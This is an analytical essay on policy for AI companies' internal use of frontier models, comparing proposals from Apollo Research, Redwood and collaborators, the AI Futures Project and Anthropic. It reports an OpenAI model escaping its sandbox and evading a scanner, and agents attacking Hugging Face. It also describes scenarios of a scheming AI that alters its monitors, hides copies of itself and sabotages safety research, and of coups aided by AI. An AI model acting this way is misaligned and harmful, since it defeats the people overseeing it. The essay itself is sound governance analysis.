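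The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists what the company wanted from Congress, which already had frontier AI bills before it:

- common protocols for testing and independent assessment
- stronger cybersecurity requirements
- clear rules for reporting incidents
- mandatory monitoring for misaligned behaviour
- prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls
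- alignment evaluations that a model must pass before deployment

The notice requirement fits the long-horizon model's escape from its sandbox almost exactly. If it applied to models in internal use, a law requiring prompt notice could have shortened OpenAI's delay in explaining the escape by many weeks. The Next Web's list doesn't specify who would receive the notice, so the public might have had to wait just as long.

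The list does not specify whether "deployment" includes internal use, so it is unclear whether the evaluations would protect against internal risks. The long-horizon model would have had to pass them before OpenAI's staff used it if internal use counts, but employees could have used it for months beforehand if only public release does. OpenAI's defence of limited internal use is an argument against counting internal use as deployment, but a law could allow for such use by permitting closely monitored trials before wider use inside the company.

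The list also has no specific requirement for companies to report how much of their research AI does. A company could pass every evaluation and report every incident while handing most of its research to AI. OpenAI had given this shift as a reason for making the rules mandatory.

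## Apollo Research's 2025 recommendations on internal deployment

On 17 April 2025, Apollo Research published *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report on companies' internal use of their best AI systems. The submissions that AI companies had sent to the White House a month earlier left this subject out. Stix and colleagues describe how internal use could go badly wrong, and recommend what a company should test, write down and disclose before its staff start using such a system. The recommendations are for companies, though the report accepts that governments may need to step in later.

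### Inside first, and perhaps only

The report defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Because that definition would cover even a small tool for sorting job applications, Stix and colleagues consider only highly advanced systems with broad capabilities. They also leave aside theft and most misuse by rogue employees, which METR had discussed that January.

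Apollo Research expects companies to use their best systems internally first because companies already do. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. There is less evidence that companies will keep such systems to themselves. Meta used a code-writing tool called TestGen-LLM only on its own platforms. Safe Superintelligence, which plans to sell nothing until it has built a superintelligent AI, will very probably never release the systems it makes along the way. The rest of the argument is about incentives. Selling access to its best system helps a company's rivals catch up, so the company may prefer not to sell access if it thinks the first to reach human-level AI will take the whole market.

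Later evidence mostly supports the claim about early use. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025, updated May 2026), a legal commentary by one of the Apollo report's authors, cites system cards for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. All three cards indicate that staff used versions of the model before release, although the companies later released all three models.

### A misaligned system in the research pipeline

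In one of the report's two scenarios, a company gives an AI system the broad task of improving the company's AI research. The system does well, perhaps cutting the cost of training by two thirds, so the developers give it more computing power and larger projects to run alone. It then meets obstacles, such as slow ethics reviews, legal checks and staff who want to change its goal. Quietly getting around them lets it finish more work, which its training rewards. After enough rewards, it habitually seeks resources and avoids oversight, and it hides this from the developers because they would stop it.

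The system could then alter the software that monitors it, keep hidden copies of itself, or sabotage safety research that might expose it. It could also pass its goals to the models it helps build. By the time anyone notices, copies may be running throughout the company, and the developers may be unable to regain control.

Faster research would leave people less time to catch any of this. Stix and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year, and suppose that an AI system raises this to nine times. The company would then make a year's progress in six months, since 9^½ = 3. They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but it only doubles the speed. Tripling the speed would make training 27 times as efficient each year and fit a year's progress into four months. The example also keeps the new rate constant, whereas Stix and colleagues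 worry mainly about a loop in which each system builds a better one and progress keeps accelerating.

Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) lists three conditions for this kind of loss-of-control disaster: the company uses an AI system for AI research, the system is highly capable, and it is both misaligned and inclined to scheme. The company must also give the system wide permissions and reward its results without noticing how it got them.

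Companies openly say that they meet the condition about research, and capabilities are improving quickly. Scheming is the most doubtful condition. In 2025 the evidence came from controlled experiments in which models tried to disable their oversight or copy what they took to be their own weights. Stix and colleagues describe some of this scheming as incompetent. OpenAI's long-horizon model later evaded a security scanner, but it told the user what it was doing, whereas scheming requires concealment.

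### A small group gaining power unseen

The other scenario does not require a misaligned system. A company uses AI to improve its algorithms so quickly that it pulls far ahead of everyone else. Because the gains come from software, the company needs little new hardware, so outsiders miss the usual signs. It soon has something like a vast workforce that never stops, along with intelligence analysis and hacking abilities that once belonged to states.

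Power might then pass to the company without anyone planning it, as governments come to depend on its systems for important decisions. A small group might also seize power in a coup. In the report's example, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the newest system and gradually turn it to their own ends. Coups have traditionally needed many people, but AI systems could do most of the work. The group could plant hidden loyalties in systems the army uses, hack automated weapons, or secretly develop new ones.

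This scenario assumes that software alone can produce an enormous lead, that the lead stays hidden, and that the system obeys illegal orders. A coup by hacking or hidden loyalties also requires armed forces that already rely heavily on AI. The assumption about software is seriously disputed. Ball, for example, expects shortages of computing power to slow automated research. If he is right, a company would need many more chips and data centres to get far ahead, and outsiders would be more likely to notice.

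### The recommendations

The final chapter makes five recommendations:

1. **Scheming detection and control.** Companies should expand their safety frameworks, which the report calls Frontier Safety Policies, to cover internal deployment explicitly. They should run specific evaluations for scheming and control before internal use, and apply appropriate mitigations.
2. **Internal usage policies.** Structured rules should determine who can access and use highly advanced internal systems, and under what conditions. Access should come in tiers based on necessity and, potentially, security clearance.
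3. **Oversight frameworks.** Companies should establish clear guidelines and processes for overseeing internal deployment, including two dedicated bodies, an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board.
4. **Targeted transparency.** Companies should share critical information about internal systems' capabilities, evaluations and safety measures with select stakeholders, including cleared staff and relevant government agencies. They should do this through detailed safety documentation and system cards that they prepare before internal deployment.
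5. **Disaster resilience plans.** Companies and governments should develop emergency procedures together for threats that get past the other measures.

| Recommendation | Who acts | What they write down | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming detection and control | The team runs the tests and applies the safeguards | Safety framework; report on the results | The board sees the report; government may see the results; the public sees the framework's thresholds and commitments |
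| Internal usage policies | The board writes them and the team enforces them | Who may use each system, and for what | Staff with access; possibly government |
| Oversight frameworks | The company sets up both bodies | The board's powers and procedures | Government; the public sees an outline |
| Targeted transparency | The team drafts the system card and the board shares it | System card for the internal model | Staff with access; government |
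| Disaster resilience plans | Governments, companies and outside experts | Emergency plan, based on a safety case | A government agency holds the plan |

The team would include only the company's own technical and governance staff. It would test each new system and report to the board, which would decide whether anyone else in the company could use it. The board's members could be independent experts whom the company appoints or, for systems that raise national security concerns, officials from a government agency.

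Stix and colleagues want, at a minimum, tests for scheming, because a scheming model could deliberately do badly on tests for other dangers. They also suggest that researchers develop "coup evaluations" to measure how readily a model would help someone seize power. Safeguards might include limiting the share of critical code that a system can write by itself. By the time a system can replace a top AI researcher, the company should have security strong enough to stop well-equipped attackers from stealing the system.

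Stix and colleagues recommend usage policies that narrow access as systems become more capable, which reduces the opportunities for misuse. But a coup is easiest when only a few people can use the best system and nobody else knows what it can do. Narrow access is therefore safe only if the board is independent and someone outside the company can see the policy.

### What the public would learn

The public would get a general description of the company's precautions, including the thresholds in the safety framework, whether a board existed and who sat on it, and an outline of the oversight procedures. It would not receive system cards for internal models or be told that a particular model existed. Stix and colleagues say that detailed publication could intensify the race between companies.

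Apollo's plan would share safety cases for internal models only with select government agencies, and only under certain circumstances. Six months earlier, Ball and Kokotajlo had proposed much more public disclosure, including capability notices and published safety cases.

In return, once internal deployment became a matter of national security, government agencies would receive the system cards, test results, usage policies and emergency plans, rather than just a short notice of a new capability. Elsewhere, the report says only that companies "could choose" to share test results when there is a potential threat to national security, which would let a company withhold the results that officials most needed.

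Under the plan, officials might have had a system card for OpenAI's long-horizon model before OpenAI's staff began using it. The report would also treat any event that undermines a system's safety case as an incident, including an escape from the sandbox if the safety case had relied on the sandbox. The public might still have waited two months for an explanation.

None of the documents would have to state what share of a company's research is done by AI systems. The company's usage logs would contain much of this information, but the report treats them as a tool for the board.

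### The reach of existing law

Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed laws in the United States and the European Union, and found that many could cover internal deployment. Some define a deployer as someone who uses an AI system, and several federal bills mention internal use by name. The EU's AI Act covers a system that a company supplies "for own use". The report offers these as possible readings and does not argue that courts should adopt them. Many of the state texts concern tools that make important decisions about people, so even on a broad reading they might cover a system that unfairly assigns work to a developer's engineers but not a system that does engineering work itself.

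### The call to tell home governments

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), a shorter paper from the same month, deals more directly with automated research. It reports the conclusions of a two-day workshop with 20 participants. Its authors include researchers at Redwood Research, an American AI safety group, and at Tsinghua and Fudan universities in China.

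Apollo Research sets two thresholds. A developer reaches the one for research automation when giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. Apollo recommends that by then the developer's staff thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its models, even if AI agents do most of the work. The developer should also be able to detect agents that seriously misuse its computers, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.

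The threshold for rapid improvement is probably higher. AI agents would have to be able to reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for instance within a year, with help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. They would also have to do so with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. Capabilities count as catastrophic if they would let AI disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Clymer and colleagues say AI may never cross this threshold, because software improvements alone may not produce such rapid gains.

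By that point, developers should have security good enough to stop people and AI systems from stealing critical software. They should also "rapidly disclose to their home governments" any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges or grows because of capabilities developed through AI-accelerated research. This explicitly includes what they observe in agents used only internally. Clymer and colleagues wanted to close a gap in official testing. The American and British institutes assessed models only before external deployment and could not track the models that companies were using for research.

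A system card of the kind Apollo recommends describes a model at the start of internal use, so it can go out of date as staff discover what the model can do. A duty to disclose new risks would continue for as long as the company used the model. But if the company wrongly judged a risk to be less than catastrophic, officials would have no document to check and couldn't catch the mistake. The company would also have to decide whether a capability came from AI-accelerated research, which is hard when people and AI agents work on the same project. A duty to disclose every catastrophic risk, whatever its origin, would avoid that problem.

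The paper gives no deadline for "rapidly" and calls its thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". It suggests that governments could gather information themselves through continuous testing of internal models and interviews or surveys of technical staff. It also recommends that developers track how much code AI agents write on their own and how useful employees find the agents. Those figures would show fairly well how far a company had automated its research, but the paper does not ask developers to disclose them.

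### Cost, secrecy and enforcement

Stix and colleagues answer worries about cost by building their plan around tripwires, so that a company has to act only when a system reaches a dangerous threshold. This understates the work, because a company has to test a system to find out whether it has reached a threshold, and the board would also have to approve each internal deployment. A better answer is that governments could offer help in return with security, energy supplies or faster permits. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic had already asked for this kind of help in their submissions to the White House.

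To protect secrets, outside testers would sign confidentiality agreements and might have to work in a secure environment on the company's premises, without taking anything away. The company would give sensitive documents to officials but not to the public. This reduces the risk of leaks but makes the company's claims harder for independent researchers to check.

The plan is weakest on enforcement. A company would adopt it voluntarily and appoint the board, and could replace the board unless it was legally independent. Stix and colleagues concede that an external board can fail, and cite OpenAI, where most board members lost their seats after they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 and he returned days later. They suggest an anonymous reporting channel for whistleblowers, run by an independent third party, but say that nobody should rely on it alone. A government agency that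 could veto internal deployments would be a stronger check, but giving it that power over an unwilling company would require legislation, which is outside the report's scope.

### When testing becomes deployment

A rule that begins at internal deployment needs to distinguish deployment from testing. Apollo's definition does not, because testing a model is also a use by the developing organisation. The recommended procedure roughly separates the two by having the Internal Deployment Team test the system first, while everyone else must wait for the board's decision before using it.

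In an appendix on the AI Act, Stix and colleagues discuss Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a system into service. They argue that the exemption ends when the company makes the system available for use, for example to help develop its successor. Roughly speaking, the exemption would cover experiments that staff run on a model, but not their use of the model to run other experiments.

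The distinction is sensible, but a company can move from testing to internal deployment gradually. According to the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, which Pistillo quotes, Anthropic gave its staff several versions during late training for both provisional use and evaluation, and more people began using them over time. OpenAI's long-horizon model broke out of its sandbox during an internal evaluation, but the task was real AI research and other contestants built on the result. OpenAI could reasonably have called this testing, in which case a rule that applied only once internal deployment began might not have covered it.

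The appendix is less convincing on another exemption, for systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Stix and colleagues discuss this exemption as part of Recital 25, in the Act's preamble, and argue that a recital cannot override a binding article. But Article 2(6), which is binding, contains almost the same wording. In a later commentary, Pistillo pays particular attention to that article and calls the Act's coverage of internal deployment an open question. A developer could argue that a model it uses only for AI research is exempt, and a regulator could reply that the company's real purpose is to build commercial products.

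The report's review of other industries suggests a way to make the distinction matter less. American regulators often set conditions on testing itself. A pesticide maker needs a permit before it tries out an unregistered product. A chemical company test-marketing a new substance must state the maximum amount it will make and the maximum number of people it will expose. Even a nuclear reactor built for research needs a construction permit and an operating licence. An AI rule could similarly place light conditions on a small team's tests and add more as the system gained users or permissions.

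### Later work and signs of influence

Apollo has continued to work on the subject. Apollo Research's *An Overview of Our Current Governance Efforts* lists a TIME article with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that focused on transparency, as well as meetings with the EU's AI Office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the British AI Security Institute and congressional staff. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) examines how people could lose control of AI systems and how governments might prepare. The threat map of June 2026 traces how a misaligned system could pass its misalignment to its successors, and Apollo plans to add more detail on how to prevent this.

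Officials heard Apollo's ideas in meetings, but that doesn't show they adopted them. California's SB 53, which became law five months after the report, requires large developers to manage catastrophic risk from internal use. Meta's 2026 safety framework defines internal deployment as models "exclusively available to Meta personnel", which is close to Apollo's definition. But when the report appeared, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already applied to important agents that the company used only internally, and Anthropic's framework already included a threshold for automated AI research.

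The recommendation to give officials a system card before internal use begins would tell outsiders the most, but there is less sign that developers have adopted it. The cards that Pistillo cites mention internal use only after the fact. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), published nine months after Apollo's report, found that governments and the public still generally lacked basic information about internal deployment, and that legal duties began mainly at external release.

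## The AI Futures Project: from public reporting to full research transparency

In April 2025, six months after his article with Ball, Kokotajlo asked for much more in the AI Futures Project essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. It proposes that companies publish continually updated scores for their internal models and let thousands of outside researchers use those models. In July 2026, the project went further and proposed making nearly all frontier AI research public.

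### The case against secrecy

The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Kokotajlo defines as a system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task. He thought there was a good chance that a company would train one before the end of the decade. He expected that, by default, only the company's leaders, its security staff and a few research teams would know about it for some months.

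Companies already keep their newest capabilities to themselves for a while. Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically announce a frontier capability about three to nine months after it first exists. He gave no data, but his estimate is consistent with the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI had for six months before releasing it, according to Stix and colleagues. The wait for a system card can be longer, because a company may announce a capability without releasing the model, as OpenAI did with its long-horizon model.

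Kokotajlo expected companies to stay silent longer once they had AGI. Their leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competition and, privately, a government order to stop. The secret would also be easier to keep, because a company whose AI systems do the research can tell fewer employees. He compared these leaders to those of the Manhattan Project, who hid the atomic bomb from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding.

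Very few people would then be able to catch a mistake. Kokotajlo predicted that a few dozen people would check whether the newest systems were trustworthy, and that a similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide what to do. That group might have to choose, for instance, whether to rebuild a system so that people could monitor its thoughts, which would take time and money and make it less capable. Kokotajlo thought AI developers would have to rely more on speculation than the physicists did when they calculated whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere.

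Kokotajlo had a cynical explanation for why companies would involve the White House. If they hid a project from the president and an employee spoke up, the president might shut it down, but if they had already asked him to help keep the technology from China, he would consider the same employee a traitor. If Kokotajlo is right, this is a problem for any plan, including Apollo Research's, that gives the important documents to officials and only an outline to the public.

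Kokotajlo feared roughly the same two outcomes as Apollo Research. He thought the small group would most likely end up with misaligned systems it believed were safe, because hurried, largely automated research would probably produce a few that hid their faults. If the systems did obey, the group might be tempted to keep its unprecedented power, if only to avoid prosecution for earlier reckless decisions.

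Kokotajlo said he was not confident in all this. He noted, for example, that companies could not hide AGI if it had to learn from millions of conversations with customers. However, the case for disclosure does not depend on every step being right, since a few dozen insiders can also miss an ordinary fault. OpenAI discovered the weakness in its long-horizon model's sandbox only after the model escaped.

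### A change of mind about the race

Kokotajlo used to think that openness about AGI would be bad for humanity. He expected it to intensify the race, and he expected the winner to be whoever cut corners on safety or used AI most aggressively to seize power. The best protection, it seemed to him, was for responsible people to build AGI first.

By 2025 Kokotajlo thought rivals would race about as hard as they could whatever a company announced, so secrecy would do little to slow them. He also expected the Chinese government to find out anyway, through spying and hacking. Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did, and if the same happens with AGI, secrecy will mostly keep the American public uninformed. Kokotajlo had also come to think that even well-meaning people would be tempted to abuse the power AGI would give them.

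He proposed a compromise between publishing a model's weights and keeping everything secret. The public would know what the best systems can do and be able to criticise the people making decisions about them. Scientists could study the latest models without terrorists getting the weights.

### What companies would publish

Kokotajlo wanted chief executives to promise publicly that they would not train AGI in secret, even if they could. Reporting requirements, whether voluntary or imposed by government, would then make it hard to break the promise unnoticed. He gave three examples.

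Once its models reached certain benchmark scores, a company would post a public leaderboard with its best internal results on every capability of interest. Capability also triggers the notice in the 2024 article, but the leaderboard would be a continuing duty. If the company kept it up to date, the leaderboard would also show improvements that fall between the broad levels of a safety framework. Kokotajlo left the benchmarks and scores blank, and any list would need regular revision because models soon reach the maximum score on a test. The leaderboard could include tests of AI research but, like the notice, would not show how much of its AI research a company had handed to its models.

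The company would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers access to every model it was still using internally. They would query the models online, under heavy monitoring, and would never hold the weights. Internal use alone creates this duty, regardless of any release or test result. Under this commitment, thousands of people could have looked for the long-horizon model's habit of evading restrictions, and the model's existence could hardly have stayed secret. But the commitment covers only models still in use, so the researchers might have lost access when OpenAI paused the model, which was when they had most reason to study it.

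The essay does not specify whether outsiders would get the same version of the model as employees. Giving ten thousand people a helpful-only model, which lacks the usual refusals, would be risky even with monitoring, but they would learn less about what employees could do if they got the customer version.

Finally, the company would publish a safety case explaining why it did not think it was endangering the public, keep it up to date and invite comments. Employees could criticise it on social media without company approval. The 2024 article had already called for published safety cases for internal models. Keeping them current would help outsiders learn about research automation, since a company that handed much more of its research to AI systems might have to revise its argument, though it would not necessarily have to publish a figure for how much it had automated.

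Kokotajlo acknowledged that the same small group would still make the decisions. But he thought that 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower would go into checking the safety cases and studying the models, and that a wider range of people could influence the discussion.

### The EU Code and a guest post on American policy

The AI Futures Project also wanted companies to keep governments informed. In its post on the EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, the project warned against a company telling officials nothing until it had a superhuman AI researcher and called the president at midnight for help. It described the Code as an incremental but important step.

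On the project's reading, however, companies do not have to file reports on models they keep off the EU market. European officials would probably not know about a model used only for internal research, although they might infer its existence from other evidence, such as the company's risk forecasts. The project also thought the Code did too little to inform the public.

The AI Futures Project expected the gap in coverage to grow as companies moved computing power from serving customers to automated research. It thought they would then release fewer models, file fewer reports and care less about fines or losing access to the European market. The project therefore wanted the United States to pass a similar law, with more public disclosure.

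*Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post by Marsh on the project's blog, had different priorities. The post is not an official position, though most of the project's staff tentatively agreed with it, according to an introductory note. Marsh mainly asked for a joint congressional committee on AGI and better control of AI chips. The government would keep a registry of the chips' locations and owners. It would also develop equipment to restrict a data centre to running finished models (inference), so that nobody could use it to train new ones.

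Neither request would require companies to publish anything, but the committee could use subpoenas to get confidential information about internal models. Marsh also suggested that the United States and China begin by agreeing to be open with each other about AI progress and to check each other's large data centres. The project's next plan relied on a much more ambitious version of that agreement.

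### Total research transparency

On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*. In its launch post, *AI 2040*, the project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Superintelligence here means AI that is better than the best humans at everything, as well as faster and cheaper.

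Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the plan's first principle is buying time and its second is total research transparency. According to Axios' *First look*, he wanted companies to be open about "everything but the model weights".

Total research transparency would make companies give up most of their trade secrets. It also depends on an agreement between the United States and China, under which both would monitor the data centres where frontier research takes place. By contrast, Congress could require the capability notice of 2024 without consulting any other country, and a company could comply in a few sentences.

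The plan separates research from inference. Inference data centres would run only approved models, for customers and most other users. Research data centres would handle experiments and training runs. Technology companies would still own and operate them, and American and Chinese auditors would make sure the companies logged their activities.

Some of the logs, including the weights, the models' internal calculations and some of the training data, would go into a database that no human could read, not even the company's own researchers. The rest, including code, prompts and the AI systems' written reasoning, would go into a second internal database, from which anyone could request material. Whatever left the data centre would also appear in a public database. Members of the public could rent computers inside a research centre and run their own experiments on partly trained models, with the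 same access as the company's researchers.

The plan limits outgoing information to about one megabyte a second and allocates the capacity by auction. The limit is meant to protect the weights, which take up far more space than code or research notes. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Sending it out would take almost 12 days using the whole connection, or more than three years using 1 per cent of it. The limit alone would not prevent a theft, but it would give people time to notice one in the public record. The centres would also need a separate, much faster connection, with its own protection, to send finished models to the inference centres.

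### What the plan would reveal about internal use

Public release would matter much less under this plan, because outsiders could follow a model from the start of its training. They could also see how far a company had automated its research. AI systems that do AI research would have to run inside the research centres, where their prompts and reasoning would be available on request. Outsiders could count how many experiments these systems had designed and run. None of the earlier proposals by Ball, Kokotajlo or Apollo Research would have required a company to publish that information.

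If the same records had been available, contestants in the speedrun could have requested the session log of OpenAI's long-horizon model when they first saw the code, instead of waiting two months for OpenAI's explanation.

Other internal uses would be harder to see. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that ordinary inference would remain as private as it is now. The plan requires logs for especially dangerous work, such as building robots or research relevant to engineered pandemics, and safety researchers could study them. But the public would not see an executive asking the company's best model for help with a lawsuit, a public relations campaign or a search for employees who leak, all uses Kokotajlo had mentioned in his 2025 essay. The plan keeps frontier models available to customers, so other people could at least test the kind of model the executive was using.

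### Three alternatives and their leaks

The AI Futures Project considered three other schemes. Under filtered transparency, researchers would work inside a security boundary, and the public would see only reports that both governments had approved, with some details removed. Under algorithmic security, researchers and auditors would have to stay on site and could not send information out. The third is a ban on large-scale AI research, which the project regards as a separate plan.

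| Scheme | What the public could check | Algorithmic progress that would leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code, experiments and training runs | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Approved reports, perhaps heavily redacted | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing about the research | About 14% |
| Ban on large-scale research | No such research to check | No estimate |

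The authors, who are not security experts, call these estimates very rough and say they would welcome forecasts from people who are. Even total research transparency would not leak everything, because some progress comes from large private datasets and from methods that need enormous computing power. Filtered transparency would still leak nearly half, mainly because researchers come and go and can remember what they have learned.

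On these figures, full publication would leak 20 percentage points more than filtered transparency, a fairly modest drawback given that everyone could check the research. It would leak almost five times as much as algorithmic security, but that scheme requires confining researchers to the site and trusting the auditors there. The figures also leave out timing, and a foreign government gains less from stealing an algorithm after a year than from downloading it on the first day.

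### Whether openness helps rivals and covert projects

In 2025, Google asked the White House to oppose disclosures that would help competitors copy its products. Total research transparency would deliberately help competitors, because the AI Futures Project wants companies in several countries to catch up with the leaders so that no single company or government controls the best AI.

They also concede that published algorithms would help covert projects, which might use them to build powerful AI in breach of the agreement. They reply that keeping algorithms secret from a determined state is extremely difficult, so it is better to slow the discovery of new ones. The United States and China would regulate the pace of research, and companies would have less reason to look for new algorithms if they had to share them immediately. The agreement would also track new chips, making it harder to assemble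 a large secret data centre. They think a covert project is a smaller danger than bad regulation, which they consider more likely when only a few insiders can see the evidence.

Kokotajlo's earlier argument, that China will find out anyway, works well for his 2025 proposals because a leaderboard or a safety case mostly tells a rival what a model can do, which spies may already know. The argument is weaker for algorithms. If spies could get everything, about the same share would leak under every scheme, but the authors expect 67 per cent to leak under one and 14 per cent under another. It is also uncertain whether rivals are already racing as hard as they can, since news of a breakthrough might tell them which line of research to fund.

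In the discussion of the plan's launch post, a reader told the AI Futures Project that someone might publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, in which case controls on giant data centres would not help much. The reader wanted to restrict advanced AI research to researchers with security clearances, with criminal penalties for sharing it. Someone replying on the project's behalf agreed that this would have some benefits, but objected that it would make public assessment of risks and safety cases worse. Another participant pointed out that the American and Chinese governments would still have the algorithm, and either could use it without the other knowing.

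The risk depends largely on how much computing power new algorithms need. One participant estimated that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If so, most published discoveries would be of little use to a group without a large data centre. But even one exception could cause the disaster the reader feared, and nobody can withdraw an algorithm once it is public.

The agreement could also collapse. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that ten times as much computing power might make AI research about three times as fast, and the plan allows computing power to keep growing. If the United States and China stopped cooperating after several years, they could therefore race much faster than before. As a safeguard, the plan would give both governments switches to destroy the new data centres. Using the switches would remove the extra computing power, but both countries would keep everything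 they had learned from each other's research.

The AI Futures Project also recognises that a company that has to publish everything might avoid safety tests that could make its models look bad. Outsiders could run many of the missing tests themselves under Plan A, but they could not do so with a leaderboard alone.

### Reactions to the plan

The newsletter Planned Obsolescence published a sympathetic commentary by a METR employee who had just spent months gathering information from AI companies for a report on the risk of losing control of AI. METR had to justify in advance how each piece of information it wanted to publish was connected to misalignment. It could ask, for instance, whether models reasoned in a private code instead of English, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all said theirs did not. But it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail.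 A friend of the writer compared this to checking a building's security by asking about unlocked doors without seeing the blueprints.

Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers, and the companies could remove anything from the published report. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss all the information. When the group could consult more people, those people raised many new considerations. This is one person's account, but it is good evidence for wider openness because it shows what went wrong when a few outsiders had limited access.

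Even so, the commentary calls total research transparency "a very tall order" because the United States would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and would lose much of its lead over China. The writer expects a more limited system in which outside auditors examine the companies, and hopes auditors will increasingly work inside them.

Semafor wrote that the plan "reads a bit like a fairy tale", because it requires world leaders to put aside politics and greed. It also noted that supporters of rapid AI development reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. Kokotajlo did not expect a receptive audience either, but he told Axios that it was still worth recommending what would actually be good. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* gives another reason for publishing the plan, which is to set a minimum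 standard. When a politician proposes an alternative, people can ask whether the outcome would be at least as good.

In the Lawfare interview, host Kevin Frazier said Kokotajlo had raised his estimate of the plan's chances from 15 to 18 per cent after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Kokotajlo used the attack to argue for openness and complained that OpenAI was releasing the details a few at a time. He said that with total research transparency, people could have seen the whole incident and would already be having a much better discussion of it.

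Kokotajlo also regretted that the scenario did not include more serious domestic regulation before the United States and China reach their agreement. He now thought such regulation might be easier to achieve and would make an agreement with China more likely. Almost nothing important happens in the scenario before the agreement. Congress does pass an "AI Transparency Act of 2027", but Kokotajlo told Frazier that reforms of this kind, though good, would not end the race.

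That August the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for domestic rules. It followed an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. The project takes controlling the pace to mean influencing when companies develop AI above a given level of capability, whether in one country or internationally. A government trying to do that would need to know what companies' internal models could already do.

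## Anthropic's proposals of July 2025 and June 2026

Anthropic published outlines of a law for frontier AI developers in July 2025 and June 2026. Both would require much less than the AI Futures Project's plan. Companies could keep their trade secrets, and Congress or a state could act without waiting for China. The two-page 2025 outline would make companies publish safety frameworks and system cards. The 2026 outline adds regular risk reports that cover some internal models, reviews by outside evaluators, and a government agency with some power over dangerous models.

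### The July 2025 framework

In June 2025 Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in the New York Times that this was "far too blunt an instrument" and asked for a federal transparency standard instead. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, he noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published information about their safety practices, but thought their incentive to do so might change as their models became more powerful.

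Anthropic published its framework on 7 July 2025. The accompanying post, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), argued that a law would prevent developers from withdrawing disclosures that were then voluntary. Anthropic wanted the law to be light because methods of testing AI go out of date within months, and it hoped the disclosures would help policymakers decide whether to regulate further. A light law also suited the politics of the time, since Axios noted that the Trump administration was not interested in strict rules.

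Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* covers companies that develop frontier models, which a legislature would define by some combination of computing power, computing cost, test performance, revenue and research spending. The framework gives no figures for these thresholds, but in its post Anthropic suggests annual revenue on the order of $100 million, or annual research or capital spending on the order of $1 billion, and invites start-ups to comment.

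Anthropic would exempt small companies by either a revenue threshold or a research spending threshold. If legislators chose revenue alone, they would exempt a company that spends billions on research and sells nothing, which is the kind of company most likely to use its models only internally.

A covered company would have to write and follow a secure development framework, Anthropic's name for a safety framework. The framework would describe how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, which models the framework applies to, how the company can change it, which officer is responsible for it, and how employees can raise concerns. The company would publish the framework on its website, certify that it complies, and keep old versions for at least five years. Anthropic compared the requirement to its own Responsible Scaling Policy, so the proposed law would largely require its competitors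 to do what Anthropic already did.

The company would also publish a system card "at the time of deployment" of a new model, or when it adds a substantial new capability to an existing one. The card would summarise the tests, their results and the safeguards. In either document, the company could leave out trade secrets, confidential business information, and anything that would seriously compromise public safety or the model's security. It would have to note and briefly justify each omission.

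The law would forbid intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance with the framework. The attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations, but companies would have 30 days to correct a violation and avoid the penalty, known as a right to cure. Anthropic did not specify when the 30 days begin. In other laws, they usually begin when the authorities notify the company. If the same applied here, a company that released a model without a system card could probably publish one after receiving the notice and pay no penalty.

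### What the word "deployment" leaves out

The 2025 framework ties the date of the system card to deployment but does not define deployment. Anthropic almost certainly meant public release, although someone could argue that a company deploys a model when its own engineers start using it. Amodei's op-ed was about what companies do before releasing models to the public, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalled that Anthropic had long supported risk assessment requirements "on commercially released models". If deployment means public release, a model that stays inside the company never needs a system card.

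One clause does apply earlier, requiring the company to publish the framework under which it is "currently developing and evaluating models". The company could not publish rules for its products while using different rules, or none, for a model still in training. The clause is useful protection against lying, because a company that claimed to follow the published framework but ignored it for an internal model would be making a false statement, and an employee who knew could report a clear violation of the law.

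But the clause would reveal little about any particular model. The framework has to identify the models it applies to, but a company could avoid naming an unreleased one by writing "all our frontier models" or by redacting the name as a trade secret. The company would publish its testing plan, but it would publish the results only in a system card.

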